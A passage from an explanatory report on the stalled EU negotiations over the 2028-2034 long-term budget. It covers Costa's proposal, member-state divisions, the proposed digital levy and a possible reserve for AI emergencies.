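The EU's next long-term budget will determine what it can contribute from 2028 to 2034. The Commission proposed almost €2 trillion in July 2025. On 21 November 2026, António Costa, who chairs the European Council, suggested €1.78 trillion. After more than 12 hours of talks, leaders rejected that too and planned to try again on 17–18 December, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget*.

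Seven governments, including the German and Dutch ones, want deeper cuts to the EU budget, while 17 want to protect spending on farming and poorer regions (Report, *Boycott of negotiations, deep divisions*, 2026). Most also want more money for defence and innovation but disagree about what to cut in return. The EU needs a deal by the end of 2026 to pass the spending laws in 2027 and avoid a funding gap from January 2028 (Fakti.bg, *EU ends Brussels summit without budget deal*).

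Costa's budget proposal can be presented as an increase or a cut, depending on the baseline. Compared with the 2021–2027 budget, he would raise spending on competitiveness by 120 per cent and on defence by 232 per cent, according to Prompt Media's *Liderii UE nu au ajuns la un acord privind bugetul multianual 2028-2034* (2026). Compared with the Commission's proposal, he would cut the joint budget line for resilience, security, the defence industry and space from €130.7 billion to €91.7 billion, according to Irtafax's *ЄС не погодив семирічний бюджет, Кошта пропонує скоротити видатки на €204 млрд*. Even if the EU spent all €91.7 billion on computing, it would cover less than a fifth of the cost of the 15 per cent target.

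Costa hopes to raise about €60 billion a year from new sources, including a 3 per cent levy on the turnover of large digital companies. Libnanews reports that the levy would cover activities such as online advertising, and that governments would not aim to agree on the details until 2027. The levy might not apply to most AI subscriptions and might still provoke the US government. Merz doubts that the new sources would raise much.

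A budget that runs until 2034 also needs money for unforeseen events. Costa's proposal already includes a reserve of up to €88.9 billion for Ukraine, and leaders could add a much smaller one for AI emergencies. All 27 governments have to approve the seven-year framework, but ministers adopt each annual budget within it by qualified majority, together with the European Parliament, so if leaders create the reserve now, no single government could later veto its use.
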